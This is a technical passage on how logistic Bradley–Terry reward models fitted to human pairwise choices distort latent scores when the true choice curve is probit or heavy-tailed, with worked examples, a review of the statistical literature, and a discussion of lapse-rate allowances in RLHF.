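# Fitting a Logistic Reward Model to Human Choices That Are Not Logistic

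## From choices to scores: the link function and what a wrong one does

A paired comparison is a judgement between two items, such as which of two soups tastes better or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. People find it easier to compare two things than to put a long list in order, and since the 1920s statisticians have had ways to turn many such judgements into scores on one scale. Machine learning now uses this method to train *reward models*. A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like that response. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, then train a language model to produce responses that get high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

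To get from choices to numbers, suppose that each item i has a hidden value uᵢ, its *latent score*, which drives people's choices. In reward learning this is the item's true reward. When someone compares items i and j, the *gap* Δ = uᵢ − uⱼ matters, and a curve F, the *link function*, turns the gap into a probability:

P(i beats j) = F(uᵢ − uⱼ)

F increases from 0 to 1. If the order of the items makes no difference, then F(−Δ) = 1 − F(Δ), and so F(0) = 1/2. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) presents the field's two classical models as this formula with two different choices of F.

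Nobody observes the latent scores u. Training yields a *fitted score* θᵢ for each item, using an F chosen beforehand. If people's choices follow a different curve, the fitted scores can differ from the latent ones even with unlimited data. The size of the difference depends on the shape of the true curve and on which pairs people compared.

### Two curves and where they came from

Nearly everyone chooses the *logistic link*,

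σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

and the model built on it is the Bradley–Terry model. An equivalent form gives each item a positive strength πᵢ = exp(uᵢ) and sets the probability that i beats j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), so an item three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 to rate chess players who had not all met equally often, and tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, with no sign that they knew of Zermelo, while looking for ways to analyse taste tests. Zermelo gave no argument for the curve; he simply asserted it, as Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, points out.

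The main alternative is the *probit link* Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an observer's response to an item varies from one occasion to the next, in a normal distribution around its most common value, and that the observer picks whichever item produces the stronger response at that moment. In his simplest version, Case V, responses to all items vary equally, and the chance that i beats j is Φ of the gap, measured in units of the standard deviation of the *difference* between the two responses.

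The logistic curve can be derived in a similar way. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, retell an argument that Thompson and Singh made in 1967, in which the response to an item arises from a large number of small stimuli. If the response is their average, it is normally distributed and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the largest of them, it follows one of the extreme-value distributions (used to model record floods, for example), and the Bradley–Terry model follows. We don't know which of these describes a person comparing two chatbot answers, and it may well be neither.

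Reward models today use the logistic link. A September 2026 survey by Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, writes the probability that a person prefers one response to another as σ of the difference between their rewards, and treats other links as alternatives to that default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the standard framework for learning from pairwise preferences and lists four assumptions behind it: preferences are transitive, a single number per response determines them, only the difference between the two numbers matters, and comparisons are independent of one another. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions. It does not list the logistic shape of the curve, so a population that followed Thurstone's curve exactly would meet all four conditions without being a Bradley–Terry population.

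Statisticians have mostly not worried much about which link function to use. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, likened the choice between the logistic and normal curves to that between logits and probits in biological assay, and chose the logistic because it had more extensions. Hamilton and colleagues note that fitted logistic and probit models are usually very similar, but this does not cover other link functions. The more recent *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) warns that fixing the curve before estimating the scores risks a misspecified model that performs poorly.

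### What the fit converges to

Training minimises the *logistic loss*, which for each recorded choice is −log σ(θ_w − θ_l), where w is the item that won and l the item that lost. If the winner's score is 2 points higher than the loser's, the loss is 0.13; if it is 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Minimising the total loss over all choices gives the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is maximum likelihood. In a chess table each θ is a free number, but in a reward model it is the output of a network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

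The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Analysts usually remove this ambiguity by making the scores sum to zero. The scores therefore don't measure how much a person likes the items overall. As Cattelan remarks, two people can make identical choices even though one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

Now let people's choices follow some other curve F, and let the number of comparisons grow without limit. Write pᵢⱼ = F(uᵢ − uⱼ) for the true probability that i beats j and qᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) for the modelled one. By the law of large numbers the average loss on this pair settles at

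−pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ − (1 − pᵢⱼ) log(1 − qᵢⱼ).

This splits into two parts. One is the same expression with p in place of q. It is the entropy of the choice, the loss that remains even for someone who knows the true probability, because people do not always choose the same way. The other part is

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the true probability and the modelled one. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and it measures the extra loss per comparison that comes from predicting q when the truth is p. The fitted scores appear only in this second part. So, with enough data, training arrives at the scores that make the divergence as small as possible, averaged over pairs in the proportions in which people compared them.

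This is one case of a general result. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) sketch the proof that a maximum-likelihood fit of a wrong model converges to the member of the model family closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, provided that a single closest member exists. For the logistic loss, the closest member is unique up to a constant added to every score, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every item with every other and no true probability is exactly 0 or 1. Statisticians call the limit the pseudo-true parameters, and a plainer name is *best-fitting scores*.

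Calculus gives a second description of these scores, and a handier one. The derivative of the loss on one pair with respect to θᵢ is just qᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ. At the minimum these differences, added up over all the opponents of item i, must cancel:

Σⱼ nᵢⱼ σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ, for every item i,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. On the left stands the number of wins that the fitted model predicts for item i, and on the right the number that it can expect under the true curve. This is the *win-matching condition*. With a finite data set it holds too, with the recorded wins on the right.

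A data set in Bradley's chapter shows this agreement in totals. In a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons in all, version 1 won 28 of its 140 comparisons with version 2, 15 of 54 with version 3, and 23 of 57 with version 4, for a total of 66 wins. The fitted model predicts 24.14, 17.31 and 24.54 wins. Each prediction is off, but they add up to 65.99, which differs from 66 only by rounding. Bradley's test found the misfit well within what chance produces (a statistic of 2.02 on two degrees of freedom), so the individual errors here may be due to chance alone. Under a wrong link, the individual predictions would stay off however many tasters took part, and the totals would still agree.

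Once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, a logistic fit depends on the data only through each item's total number of wins. Suppose the data include one win of item k over l, one of l over m and one of m over k. Reversing all three results leaves every item's win total, and so every fitted score, unchanged. Hamilton and colleagues give the proof, due to Bühlmann and Huber in 1963, that the Bradley–Terry model is the only one in which win totals suffice. If people really choose by the logistic curve, knowing which items beat which adds no information about the scores beyond the totals. When they choose by another curve, it does add information, which the logistic fit discards.

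### Two items fit, three may not

With two items the win-matching condition leaves no room for error. The predicted probability has to equal the true one, σ(θ₁ − θ₂) = F(Δ), and solving for the fitted gap gives

θ₁ − θ₂ = log[F(Δ) / (1 − F(Δ))] = g(Δ).

The function g is the *log-odds curve* of the true link. If the link is logistic, g(Δ) = Δ and the fit recovers the latent gap. Otherwise g bends, and the fitted gap is a distorted version of the latent one. The curve bends upwards for a probit link and flattens for a heavy-tailed link such as the Cauchy, under which large gaps still produce frequent upsets. With only two items, the predicted probability is still exactly right, so the data can never reveal that the link is wrong.

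A third item changes this. Let A lead B by a gap a, and let B lead C by a gap b. Whatever numbers the three scores are, the fitted gap from A to C is the sum of the fitted gaps from A to B and from B to C. To get all three probabilities right, the scores would need to satisfy

g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b).

Take three equally spaced items on some link that is not logistic. A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. In odds, that is 4 to 1, 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. But the logistic link multiplies odds along a chain, so after 4 to 1 and 4 to 1 it demands 16 to 1, or 94.1%. No scores satisfy all three pairs, and the result is a compromise that depends on which pairs people compared:

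| Pairs compared (equally often) | Fitted gap A–B | Fitted gap B–C | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: B beats C | Predicted: A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.25 | 1.25 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 92.4% |
| A–B and B–C | 1.39 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 94.1% |
| A–B and A–C | 1.39 | 0.81 | 80% | 69.2% | 90% |
| *True rates* | | | *80%* | *80%* | *90%* |

The estimated gap between B and C is 1.39 or 0.81 depending on a scheduling decision that doesn't involve B or C, even though the people and their latent scores are the same. With a correct link, the schedule would affect only how quickly the estimates converge, but with a wrong link it also affects the values they converge to.

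The fitted scores also depend on how closeness is measured. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines Bradley–Terry scores for data that need not follow the model. It uses least squares to choose the scores whose differences are closest to the log-odds of every pair. For the three items above, with all pairs compared, this gives gaps of 1.19, while the logistic loss gives 1.25. The two methods agree on data that follow the logistic curve.

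Only a straight line through the origin satisfies the additivity condition for all gaps. If the condition holds, then g(2a) = 2g(a), g(3a) = 3g(a) and so on. Similarly, g(a/2) is half of g(a), and this reasoning fixes g at every fractional multiple of a. Since g is increasing, its values between those multiples are fixed too, so g(Δ) = cΔ for some constant c. The link is then σ(cΔ), which is the logistic link with the scores in other units. Hamilton and colleagues recount that I. J. Good derived the Bradley–Terry model in much the same way in 1955, starting from the requirement that odds multiply along a chain.

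Thurstone treated his scale as an artificial construct, spaced so that the responses to an item are normally distributed. He observed that normality could be tested, because only one form of distribution could give consistent spacings for all the items at once. He thought that showing by experiment which form it was would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement.

Even a very large neural network cannot avoid this difficulty by learning curved scores θ = h(u). To match every probability, h(uᵢ) − h(uⱼ) would have to equal g(uᵢ − uⱼ) for all pairs. Setting uⱼ to zero shows that h must be g plus a constant, and substituting this back gives the additivity condition again. The network cannot remove this constraint because the model subtracts the scores after the network computes them.

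The argument applies only when comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A, and much of the data for reward models has no such loops. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a data set of judgements on helpful and harmless answers, at 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so each response appears in one comparison on average. For a network free to give each response any score, these would be 160,000 separate two-item cases, and it could in principle match every probability. But a reward model is useful because it scores responses that no one has judged, which it does by giving similar responses similar scores. Comparisons can therefore form loops through similar responses, even when no response is repeated. Other data sets contain actual loops. UltraFeedback, on the same list, has four responses to each of 64,000 prompts.

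Loops also make a link testable. Among n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, which a score model must reproduce with n − 1 free numbers. Two items give one probability and one free number, while the 53 language models in the Chatbot Arena data on the same list give 1,378 probabilities and 52 free numbers. Bradley tested the logistic model this way for years on food and consumer data and reported that it usually fitted well. Where it failed, the cause was often that one or more products had a characteristic the others lacked, which is a failure of the single score and not of the curve.

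### What a fit can get right

A correct link delivers three things together, and a wrong one can deliver some without the others.

The least demanding is the *ranking*, which requires only that θᵢ be larger than θⱼ whenever uᵢ is larger than uⱼ. That is enough for picking the best item from a fixed list. The fitted scores rank A above B above C under all three schedules in the table. When people compare every pair equally often, the win-matching condition preserves the order for any increasing symmetric link, but uneven schedules can change it.

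The next thing to ask of the fit is the *gaps up to one scale factor*, meaning that θᵢ − θⱼ = c(uᵢ − uⱼ) with the same c for every pair. Nobody can ask for more than this, because latent scores have no natural unit. Anyone who averages scores needs the gaps to be in proportion, and reinforcement learning averages constantly, for instance when a policy trades a frequent small gain against a rare large loss. Users have long read fitted scores this way. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's 1952 advice that any consideration of differences should rest on the logarithms of the strengths, which are the fitted scores. In the table, the gaps are correct up to scale when people compare all three pairs, but only because B is exactly halfway between A and C and the fit has to leave it there. If B were not halfway, the proportions would generally be wrong too.

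The *choice probabilities* matter to anyone who wants to forecast the next judgement. Correct gaps do not guarantee correct probabilities. For example, the schedule with all three pairs has its gaps in proportion but every probability wrong. However, if the probabilities are right for every pair in a rich enough set of items, g is a straight line, and the gaps and the ranking are right too.

None of this has to show up in the training loss. When all three pairs are compared, the logistic fit has a loss of 0.444 per comparison on the example, and the best possible loss is 0.442. When only A–B and A–C are compared, the logistic model fits the data perfectly, but the fitted gap from A to B is 1.7 times the gap from B to C, even though the latent gaps are equal.

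## Choices that follow a probit curve

The oldest alternative to the logistic curve is the probit link of Thurstone's Case V. Thurstone noticed that a person in a generous mood will think a little better of both handwriting samples they are comparing, so the two responses are correlated. Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, represented this mood with a separate term for each person and showed that the term cancels when one response is subtracted from the other. Pairwise choices can therefore follow a probit curve even when some people are much harder to please than others.

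### Lining up the curves

The logistic and normal curves have different scales, so comparing them requires a factor c that makes σ(cΔ) as close as possible to Φ(Δ). The best c depends on how closeness is measured.

| What the factor matches | c | Largest error in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The slope at a gap of zero | 1.60 | 1.8 percentage points |
| The whole curve, with the smallest maximum error | 1.70 | 0.95 percentage points |
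| The variance | 1.81 | 2.3 percentage points |

Matching the slopes of the two curves at their midpoints gives the first factor. The normal curve has a slope of 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and the logistic curve has a slope of 1/4, so c = 4 × 0.399 ≈ 1.60. Matching the variances gives 1.81, because the standard logistic distribution has a standard deviation of π/√3, or 1.81, and the standard normal has a standard deviation of 1. The middle value has no formula and is found numerically.

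With c = 1.70, the logistic curve lies above the normal one for gaps up to about 1.2 and below it for larger gaps, but the two always differ by less than one percentage point. Andrich gives the same bound and on that basis calls Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model numerically equivalent. That seems reasonable for probabilities, but a reward model outputs scores, which its users add, subtract and average.

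### Large gaps come out too large

In a two-item fit nobody gets to choose c. The fitted gap has to be g(Δ), the log-odds of the true probability, and for a probit link the multiplier g(Δ)/Δ keeps growing:

| Latent gap Δ | True probability Φ(Δ) | Fitted gap g(Δ) | Multiplier g(Δ)/Δ | Probability under σ(1.70Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.81 | 1.61 | 70.1% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 84.6% |
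| 2 | 97.7% | 3.76 | 1.88 | 96.8% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 6.61 | 2.20 | 99.4% |

As the latent gap grows, the weaker item's chance of winning falls much faster under a normal curve than under a logistic one. At a latent gap of 3, the weaker item wins once in 741 comparisons, and a logistic model reproduces that rate only with a score difference of 6.61. For large gaps, the fitted gap g(Δ) is roughly Δ²/2 + log(Δ√(2π)), so it grows with the square of the latent gap, whereas it would be proportional to the latent gap if the choices were logistic. A latent gap of 3 is six times a gap of 0.5, but the fitted gap is about eight times as large.

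The last two columns show why two such close curves can give such different scores. The probabilities 99.4% and 99.87% differ by less than half a percentage point, which is hard to see on a plot. But the corresponding odds are 164 to 1 and 740 to 1, and the logistic score is the logarithm of the odds.

With more than two items, the distortion depends on the schedule as well. Take four items with latent scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, unlimited probit choices, and three possible schedules:

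| Pairs compared (equally often) | Fitted score of item at 1 | Fitted score of item at 2 | Fitted score of item at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each item against the item at 0 | 1.67 | 3.76 | 6.61 |
| Neighbours only | 1.67 | 3.34 | 5.00 |
| All pairs | 1.74 | 3.53 | 5.27 |

The item at 0 always has a fitted score of 0. When people compare only neighbouring items, every comparison spans a latent gap of 1 and the logistic fit scales each gap by the same factor, so the fitted scores are exactly proportional to the latent ones. When people compare all pairs, the scores are still very nearly proportional, because the one comparison across a gap of 3 has little weight in the fit compared with the shorter ones. The fitted scores are distorted more when people compare distant items directly and few items in between help to fix the scale. Uneven spacing causes some distortion even when people compare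 every pair equally often. For latent scores of 0, 1 and 3, the upper gap is twice the lower one, but in the fitted scores it is 2.3 times the lower one.

The fitted scores keep the items in the correct order in all of these cases, and under a probit link only a lopsided comparison schedule can reverse that order. Averages are easier to distort. Suppose a steady policy always produces an answer 1 unit better than a baseline answer, while a risky policy produces an answer 3 units better in 30% of cases and the baseline answer otherwise. The steady policy has the higher average latent score, 1 against 0.9. But if people compared each answer only with the baseline, the fitted averages are 1.67 for the steady policy and 0.3 × 6.61 = 1.98 for the risky one, so an optimiser working on the fitted scores would choose the risky policy. The risky policy needs a success rate above 33% to have the higher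 latent average, but only 25% to have the higher fitted average. Under the all-pairs schedule, the break-even rate is again 33%.

A logistic fit to probit choices therefore overvalues rare large improvements and overstates the harm of rare large failures, though the size of these errors is unclear.

### Catching the error with three items

With three or more items, a wrong link violates the additivity condition. For probit choices among items at 0, 1 and 2, each neighbouring pair has log-odds of 1.67, so additivity would give the outer pair log-odds of 3.34, but the actual value is 3.76. A logistic model extrapolated from the neighbouring pairs would predict that the top item beats the bottom one 96.6% of the time, while the true rate is 97.7%.

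If the rates for the neighbouring pairs are already known exactly, a test at the usual 5% level needs about 1,600 comparisons of the outer pair to have an 80% chance of telling those two numbers apart. In 1,600 comparisons, the logistic model predicts 55 upsets and the probit model predicts 36, and chance typically moves such counts by six or seven.

That calculation uses a technique from Mosteller's (1951) test of Thurstone's Case V in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*. He converted each proportion into an angle with the inverse sine function, which makes the sampling error about the same whether the proportion is 60% or 97%. He then summed the squared differences between observed and fitted angles over all pairs. With k items, the test has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, which is the number of pairs minus the number of free scores. With three items, the single degree of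 freedom is the additivity condition.

A budget of 1,600 is optimistic because nobody knows the neighbouring rates exactly. If an experimenter has to estimate all three rates, the test needs roughly 2,500 comparisons of each pair, or 7,500 altogether. The training loss doesn't help either, because on this triple the best logistic fit has an average loss of 0.3283 per comparison, while a model with the true probabilities would have 0.3278.

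Other spacings do not make the two curves much easier to tell apart. With an outer gap of 1 and a middle item halfway, they are so close that the test needs about 20,000 comparisons of the outer pair, even when the neighbouring rates are known. The number falls to about 1,300 at an outer gap of 2.5, then rises at larger gaps because upsets become too rare to estimate their rate well.

Most experiments fall far short of this. Cattelan, for example, reports the choices of 303 students at the Vienna University of Economics, who said for each pair of six European universities where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Excluding those with no preference, London beat Paris 186 to 91, Paris beat Stockholm 203 to 70, and London beat Stockholm 250 to 34. The first two results have log-odds of 0.71 and 1.06, which add up to 1.78, and the third has log-odds of 2.00. The first two results imply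 that 85.6% would choose London over Stockholm under a logistic link and 86.4% under a probit link, and the observed figure was 88.0%.

The excess is in the direction a probit curve would give, whether the middle school is Paris, Barcelona, Milan or St. Gallen. But all four triples share the London–Stockholm result, so they are close to a single piece of evidence. The excess ranges from 0.17 to 0.49, with a standard error of about 0.26 each time, while a probit curve would give only 0.04 to 0.07. The standard error treats the answers as independent, though the same students answered every question. The university would have needed more than 30,000 students to detect an excess of 0.07 reliably.

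A data set with many items has many loops, and a test can pool their discrepancies because they all have the same pattern under a probit link. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (Butler, 1997) proposed sorting the comparisons by predicted probability and keeping a running total of observed successes minus expected ones. Under the right link, the total fluctuates around zero. If the choices are probit and the fit is logistic, favourites win a little less often than predicted in moderately uneven pairs and a little more often in very uneven ones. In the triple above, the fitted rates are 84.9% and 96.9%, while the true rates are 84.1% and 97.7%. A running total of the favourites' results therefore falls and then starts to rise, a pattern that no single pair would show.

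### What psychologists and statisticians concluded

Psychologists compared the two models early on, in Burke and Zinnes's *A paired comparison of pair comparisons* (1965). Chambers and Cox (1967) studied how to tell one model of yes-or-no responses from another. Hal Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) considered the whole family of models in which the probability depends only on the gap. Hamilton and colleagues cite Chambers and Cox and Stern when they write that fitted logistic and probit models are usually very similar. The sample sizes above make that easy to believe, since a classical experiment with a few hundred judgements per pair could hardly have shown otherwise.

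Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, showed that the logistic and probit curves are the two ends of a single range. In his model, two competitors score points at random moments, at average rates λᵢ and λⱼ, and the first to reach r points wins. The time each competitor needs follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter r. If r = 1, the first point decides, and i wins with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with rates in place of strengths. As r grows, each competitor's time becomes the sum of more random waits between points, and the link approaches the probit curve.

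A first-to-r contest is the same as a best-of-(2r − 1) series in which i takes each point with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), so the models between Bradley–Terry and Thurstone are easy to compute. If the top one of the three items beats the middle one 84.1% of the time, and the middle one beats the bottom one just as often, the predicted rate at which the top one beats the bottom one is 96.6% for r = 1 (Bradley–Terry), 97.1% for r = 2, 97.5% for r = 5 and 97.7% in the limit (Thurstone). The prediction is halfway from Bradley–Terry to Thurstone soon after r = 2. An experiment that can barely distinguish those two models cannot estimate r.

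Statisticians found limits to this similarity in their own data. Morimune (1979), in *Comparisons of Normal and Logistic Models in the Bivariate Dichotomous Analysis*, studied people who give two related yes-or-no responses, which the model has to describe jointly. He identified where the normal and logistic versions differ in that setting, devised a test for choosing between them, and applied it to economic data. Such a test is awkward because neither model is a special case of the other, so one can't use the usual method of checking whether an extra parameter improves the fit.

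### Different noise, same choices

We can estimate the link from pairwise choices, but we can't observe the variation in people's responses that produces it. In the late 1970s, John Yellott studied whether choice data can identify that variation, and he reviewed the answers in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (1980). He kept Thurstone's structure, in which the response to item i is uᵢ + Xᵢ and the person picks the item with the largest response, but let the noise terms Xᵢ be independent draws from any distribution, normal or not.

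Pairwise choices give surprisingly little information about the noise distribution. A choice between two items depends only on the difference between two noise terms, so such choices can't distinguish two noise distributions if the difference between two draws has the same distribution under both, up to a change of unit. Yellott described the lost information using the Fourier transform of the noise distribution, which has a size and a phase at each frequency. Subtracting one draw from another multiplies the transform by its complex conjugate, which squares the size and cancels the phase. He compared pairwise experiments with X-ray diffraction in crystallography, which also records sizes but not phases.

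The Bradley–Terry model, for example, follows from noise with the double exponential distribution, one of the extreme-value distributions. Reversing that distribution, so that its long tail points down instead of up, gives exactly the same probability for every pair. Yellott reports that other distributions, resembling neither of these, also give the same probabilities. Thurstone's normal distribution was the only one he knew of whose pairwise predictions no other distribution can duplicate. So, within this family of models, if people's pairwise choices followed a probit curve perfectly, one could conclude that the noise behind them was normal, whereas a perfect logistic curve would not determine the shape of the noise.

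The triple test still works. Given enough data, comparing three items in pairs can distinguish a logistic link from a probit one, because the two links differ by more than a change of unit. Pairwise choices cannot distinguish two kinds of noise that produce the same link. Doing so requires people to choose from more than two items at once.

If three items have latent scores of 0, 1 and 2 on the logistic scale, the top item beats the middle one 73.1% of the time and the bottom one 88.1% of the time. With double exponential noise, a person choosing among all three picks the top item 66.5% of the time. Reversing the sign of the noise leaves every pairwise rate unchanged but raises that figure to 70.2%. It would take about 1,300 three-way choices to distinguish the two cases. A Bradley–Terry model that fits pairwise data perfectly may therefore still be a few percentage points off in predicting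 which of three answers someone will like best.

In principle, choices from sets of up to three items usually determine the noise distribution up to its average and scale. Yellott proved this for any noise whose Fourier transform is never zero, which includes the normal, gamma and double exponential distributions. There are contrived exceptions, since for every n one can construct two different distributions that give the same choice probabilities for n items but not for n + 1.

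Yellott's main theorem in the 1980 paper is that, for models of this type, if choices among n items cannot distinguish two noise distributions, full rankings of n items cannot either. This holds even though a ranking of four items has 24 possible outcomes and a single choice has four.

Under the logistic model, however, a person ranking from worst to best will not, in general, produce the same orders with the same frequencies as when ranking from best to worst. Yellott searched by computer over three items, found that the difference never exceeds 0.05, and judged it practically impossible to detect by experiment. That was a fair judgement for a psychology laboratory in 1980, but differences of three or four percentage points can be detected in data sets with many thousands of judgements.

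### Does the choice between the two links matter?

The common view is that the choice between a logistic and a probit curve doesn't matter, and for many purposes that is right. Predictions of the next judgement between two fairly similar items will be off by at most a percentage point or so. Both models will put a list in the same order if the comparisons are spread evenly over it. And a study with a few hundred comparisons per pair can't show which curve is correct.

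The logistic approximation to a probit curve is less accurate for scores than for probabilities, and less accurate for extreme cases than for typical ones. A score difference of 6.61 where proportionality would give 5.1 is an error of 30%, and more data will not shrink it. For a gap of 4, the worse answer is chosen in about 3 of 100,000 comparisons under the probit curve and about 111 under a logistic curve with the factor 1.70. Both rates round to zero per cent, but the logistic rate is 35 times too high.

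Large data sets also weaken the argument that the difference between the two curves is undetectable. For a single well-chosen triple of responses, 7,500 comparisons would be enough to tell the curves apart. HH-RLHF has more than twenty times that many, but almost no response in it appears twice. A laboratory could test for the difference by having people compare a few hundred responses repeatedly, including some pairs of very unequal quality.

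The triple test may miss a probit curve, though, because the two links differ most where the favourite almost always wins, and a few careless answers there can hide the difference. If about 4% of the answers for the items at 0, 1 and 2 are coin flips and the rest follow the probit curve exactly, the outer pair's rate drops from 97.7% to 95.9% and the neighbouring pairs' rates drop from 84.1% to 82.8%. The log-odds are then 3.14 for the outer pair and 1.57 for each neighbouring pair. Since 1.57 + 1.57 = 3.14, the logistic model would pass the triple test. With more coin flips than that, the logistic fit begins to shrink large gaps instead of stretching them.

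## Choices with heavy tails: careless answers, mixed annotators and the Cauchy curve

Careless answers can hide a probit curve, and they can also give the link heavy tails, meaning frequent upsets at large gaps. An attentive person almost never picks the worse item when the gap is large, so nearly all the upsets there come from people who misread the question or clicked without looking. Heavy tails could also arise because some annotators are far less precise than others, or because a person's response to an item occasionally lands far from its usual value. In all three cases, the log-odds curve flattens as the gap grows. A logistic fit then underestimates large gaps, whereas it overestimates them when choices are probit.

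### Careless answers

Suppose that a share ε of all answers is random and the rest follow the logistic curve. Psychologists call the random answers *lapses*. A random answer favours the better item half the time, so the link becomes

F(Δ) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε/2.

With ε = 0.1, the better item wins at most 95% of its comparisons, however large the gap. A two-item fit returns the log-odds of the true probability, so the fitted gap can't exceed ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. Small gaps shrink by only about a tenth. A latent gap of 1 becomes 0.89, a gap of 3 becomes 2.28, and a gap of 5 becomes 2.82.

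Near the ceiling, the win rate in a direct comparison barely depends on how far apart two items are. An item 5 units ahead wins 94.4% of the time and an item 10 units ahead wins 95.0%, and it takes about 11,000 comparisons to tell those rates apart. Items in between help a great deal. If people compare eleven items spaced one unit apart, each with its neighbour, the fitted gap is 0.89 per step and 8.9 between the two ends. Comparing the two ends directly gives only 2.94. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, describe the extreme case, in which the labels contain no noise. A reward of 10 against 11 then produces the same label as 10 against 100, and the reward model can learn the difference only if the comparisons happen to include clips with rewards in between.

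Lapses are easy to detect with three items if the items are far enough apart. With items at 0, 3 and 6, each neighbouring pair has log-odds of 2.28, so a logistic model predicts that the top item beats the bottom one 99.0% of the time, while the true rate is 94.8%. If the neighbouring rates are known, about 120 comparisons of the top and bottom items are enough to show the difference. With items at 0, 1 and 2, it would take about 7,000.

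### The ten per cent allowance

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for careless answers when fitting their reward model. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the one they preferred. The reward model gave a reward to every moment of a clip, and the logistic link turned the difference between the two clips' total rewards into a choice probability. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They reasoned that people have "a constant probability of making an error", however much better one clip is than the other.

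Training replaces the model's predicted probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, which reduces the effect of a single odd label. If someone picks a clip that the model scores 10 points lower than the other, the ordinary logistic loss is 10 and training pushes the two scores together at nearly full strength. With the replacement, the loss is 3.0 and the push is less than a thousandth as strong, so the label has little effect on training.

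If exactly 10% of answers are random, this correction removes the compression and the best-fitting scores equal the latent ones. Too small an allowance leaves some of the compression in place, while too large an allowance makes the gaps between scores too wide. For example, if only 5% of answers are random and the model allows for 10%, then any pair with a latent gap above 3.6 has a win rate above 95%, which the model cannot reach with any finite score difference. Training would keep pushing those two scores apart until something such as regularisation stopped it.

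It is hard to tell how much the allowance helped. Christiano and colleagues write that their modifications were useful in early experiments, but none of the six variations in their ablation study removes the allowance. The ablations also used labels from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, so there were no lapses to correct for.

Ibarz and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random in their work on nine Atari games, to stop the model from overfitting to mistaken labels. Their human annotators made mistakes at rates of 5% to 10%. Since a random answer is right half the time, annotators would have to answer at random 10% to 20% of the time to make that many mistakes, though some of the mistakes were probably close calls. When they added errors to synthetic labels at similar rates, the agent's performance fell little in most games, but it did much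 worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, estimated the rate of random answers from data instead of assuming it. They fitted three preference models, each with and without a constant rate of random answers, to 1,812 human preferences between short clips of a delivery vehicle driving around a grid. To their surprise, the extra parameter did not change any model's loss on held-out data, to three decimal places.

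The way Knox and colleagues filtered their data probably explains much of it. They recruited 143 people and dropped 58 who did badly on a comprehension test. They then dropped 35 of the remaining 85 (41%) who had at least once preferred a clip in which the vehicle hits a sheep, which the task punishes heavily. This second filter removes people for making a mistake at a very large gap, which is what a lapse rate is supposed to describe. Each person judged 50 pairs, and if about ten of them involved a sheep, the filter would remove about 40% of people at a 5% error rate. Knox and colleagues attribute these choices to inattention or a poor understanding of the task.

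Descriptions of later reward models for language models mostly leave out the allowance for lapses, as Fang and colleagues do in their logistic formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, also describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, and adds that the Bradley–Terry model is useful because its loss is simple, even though it doesn't capture every source of variation in preferences. Some simulations leave lapses out too. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a strong reward model replaces the human annotator and gives the correct label with probability σ(βΔ), where β sets the quality of the annotation. This simulated annotator makes many mistakes on close pairs and almost none on lopsided ones, so experiments with it can't show how lapses affect a fit.

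### Annotators of unequal precision

Upsets can persist at large gaps even if nobody ever answers at random. Suppose that all annotators agree on the latent scores, but half of them choose by σ(3Δ) and half by σ(0.3Δ). The first group is precise and the second is noisy. A data set that pools their answers has the link

F(Δ) = ½σ(3Δ) + ½σ(0.3Δ).

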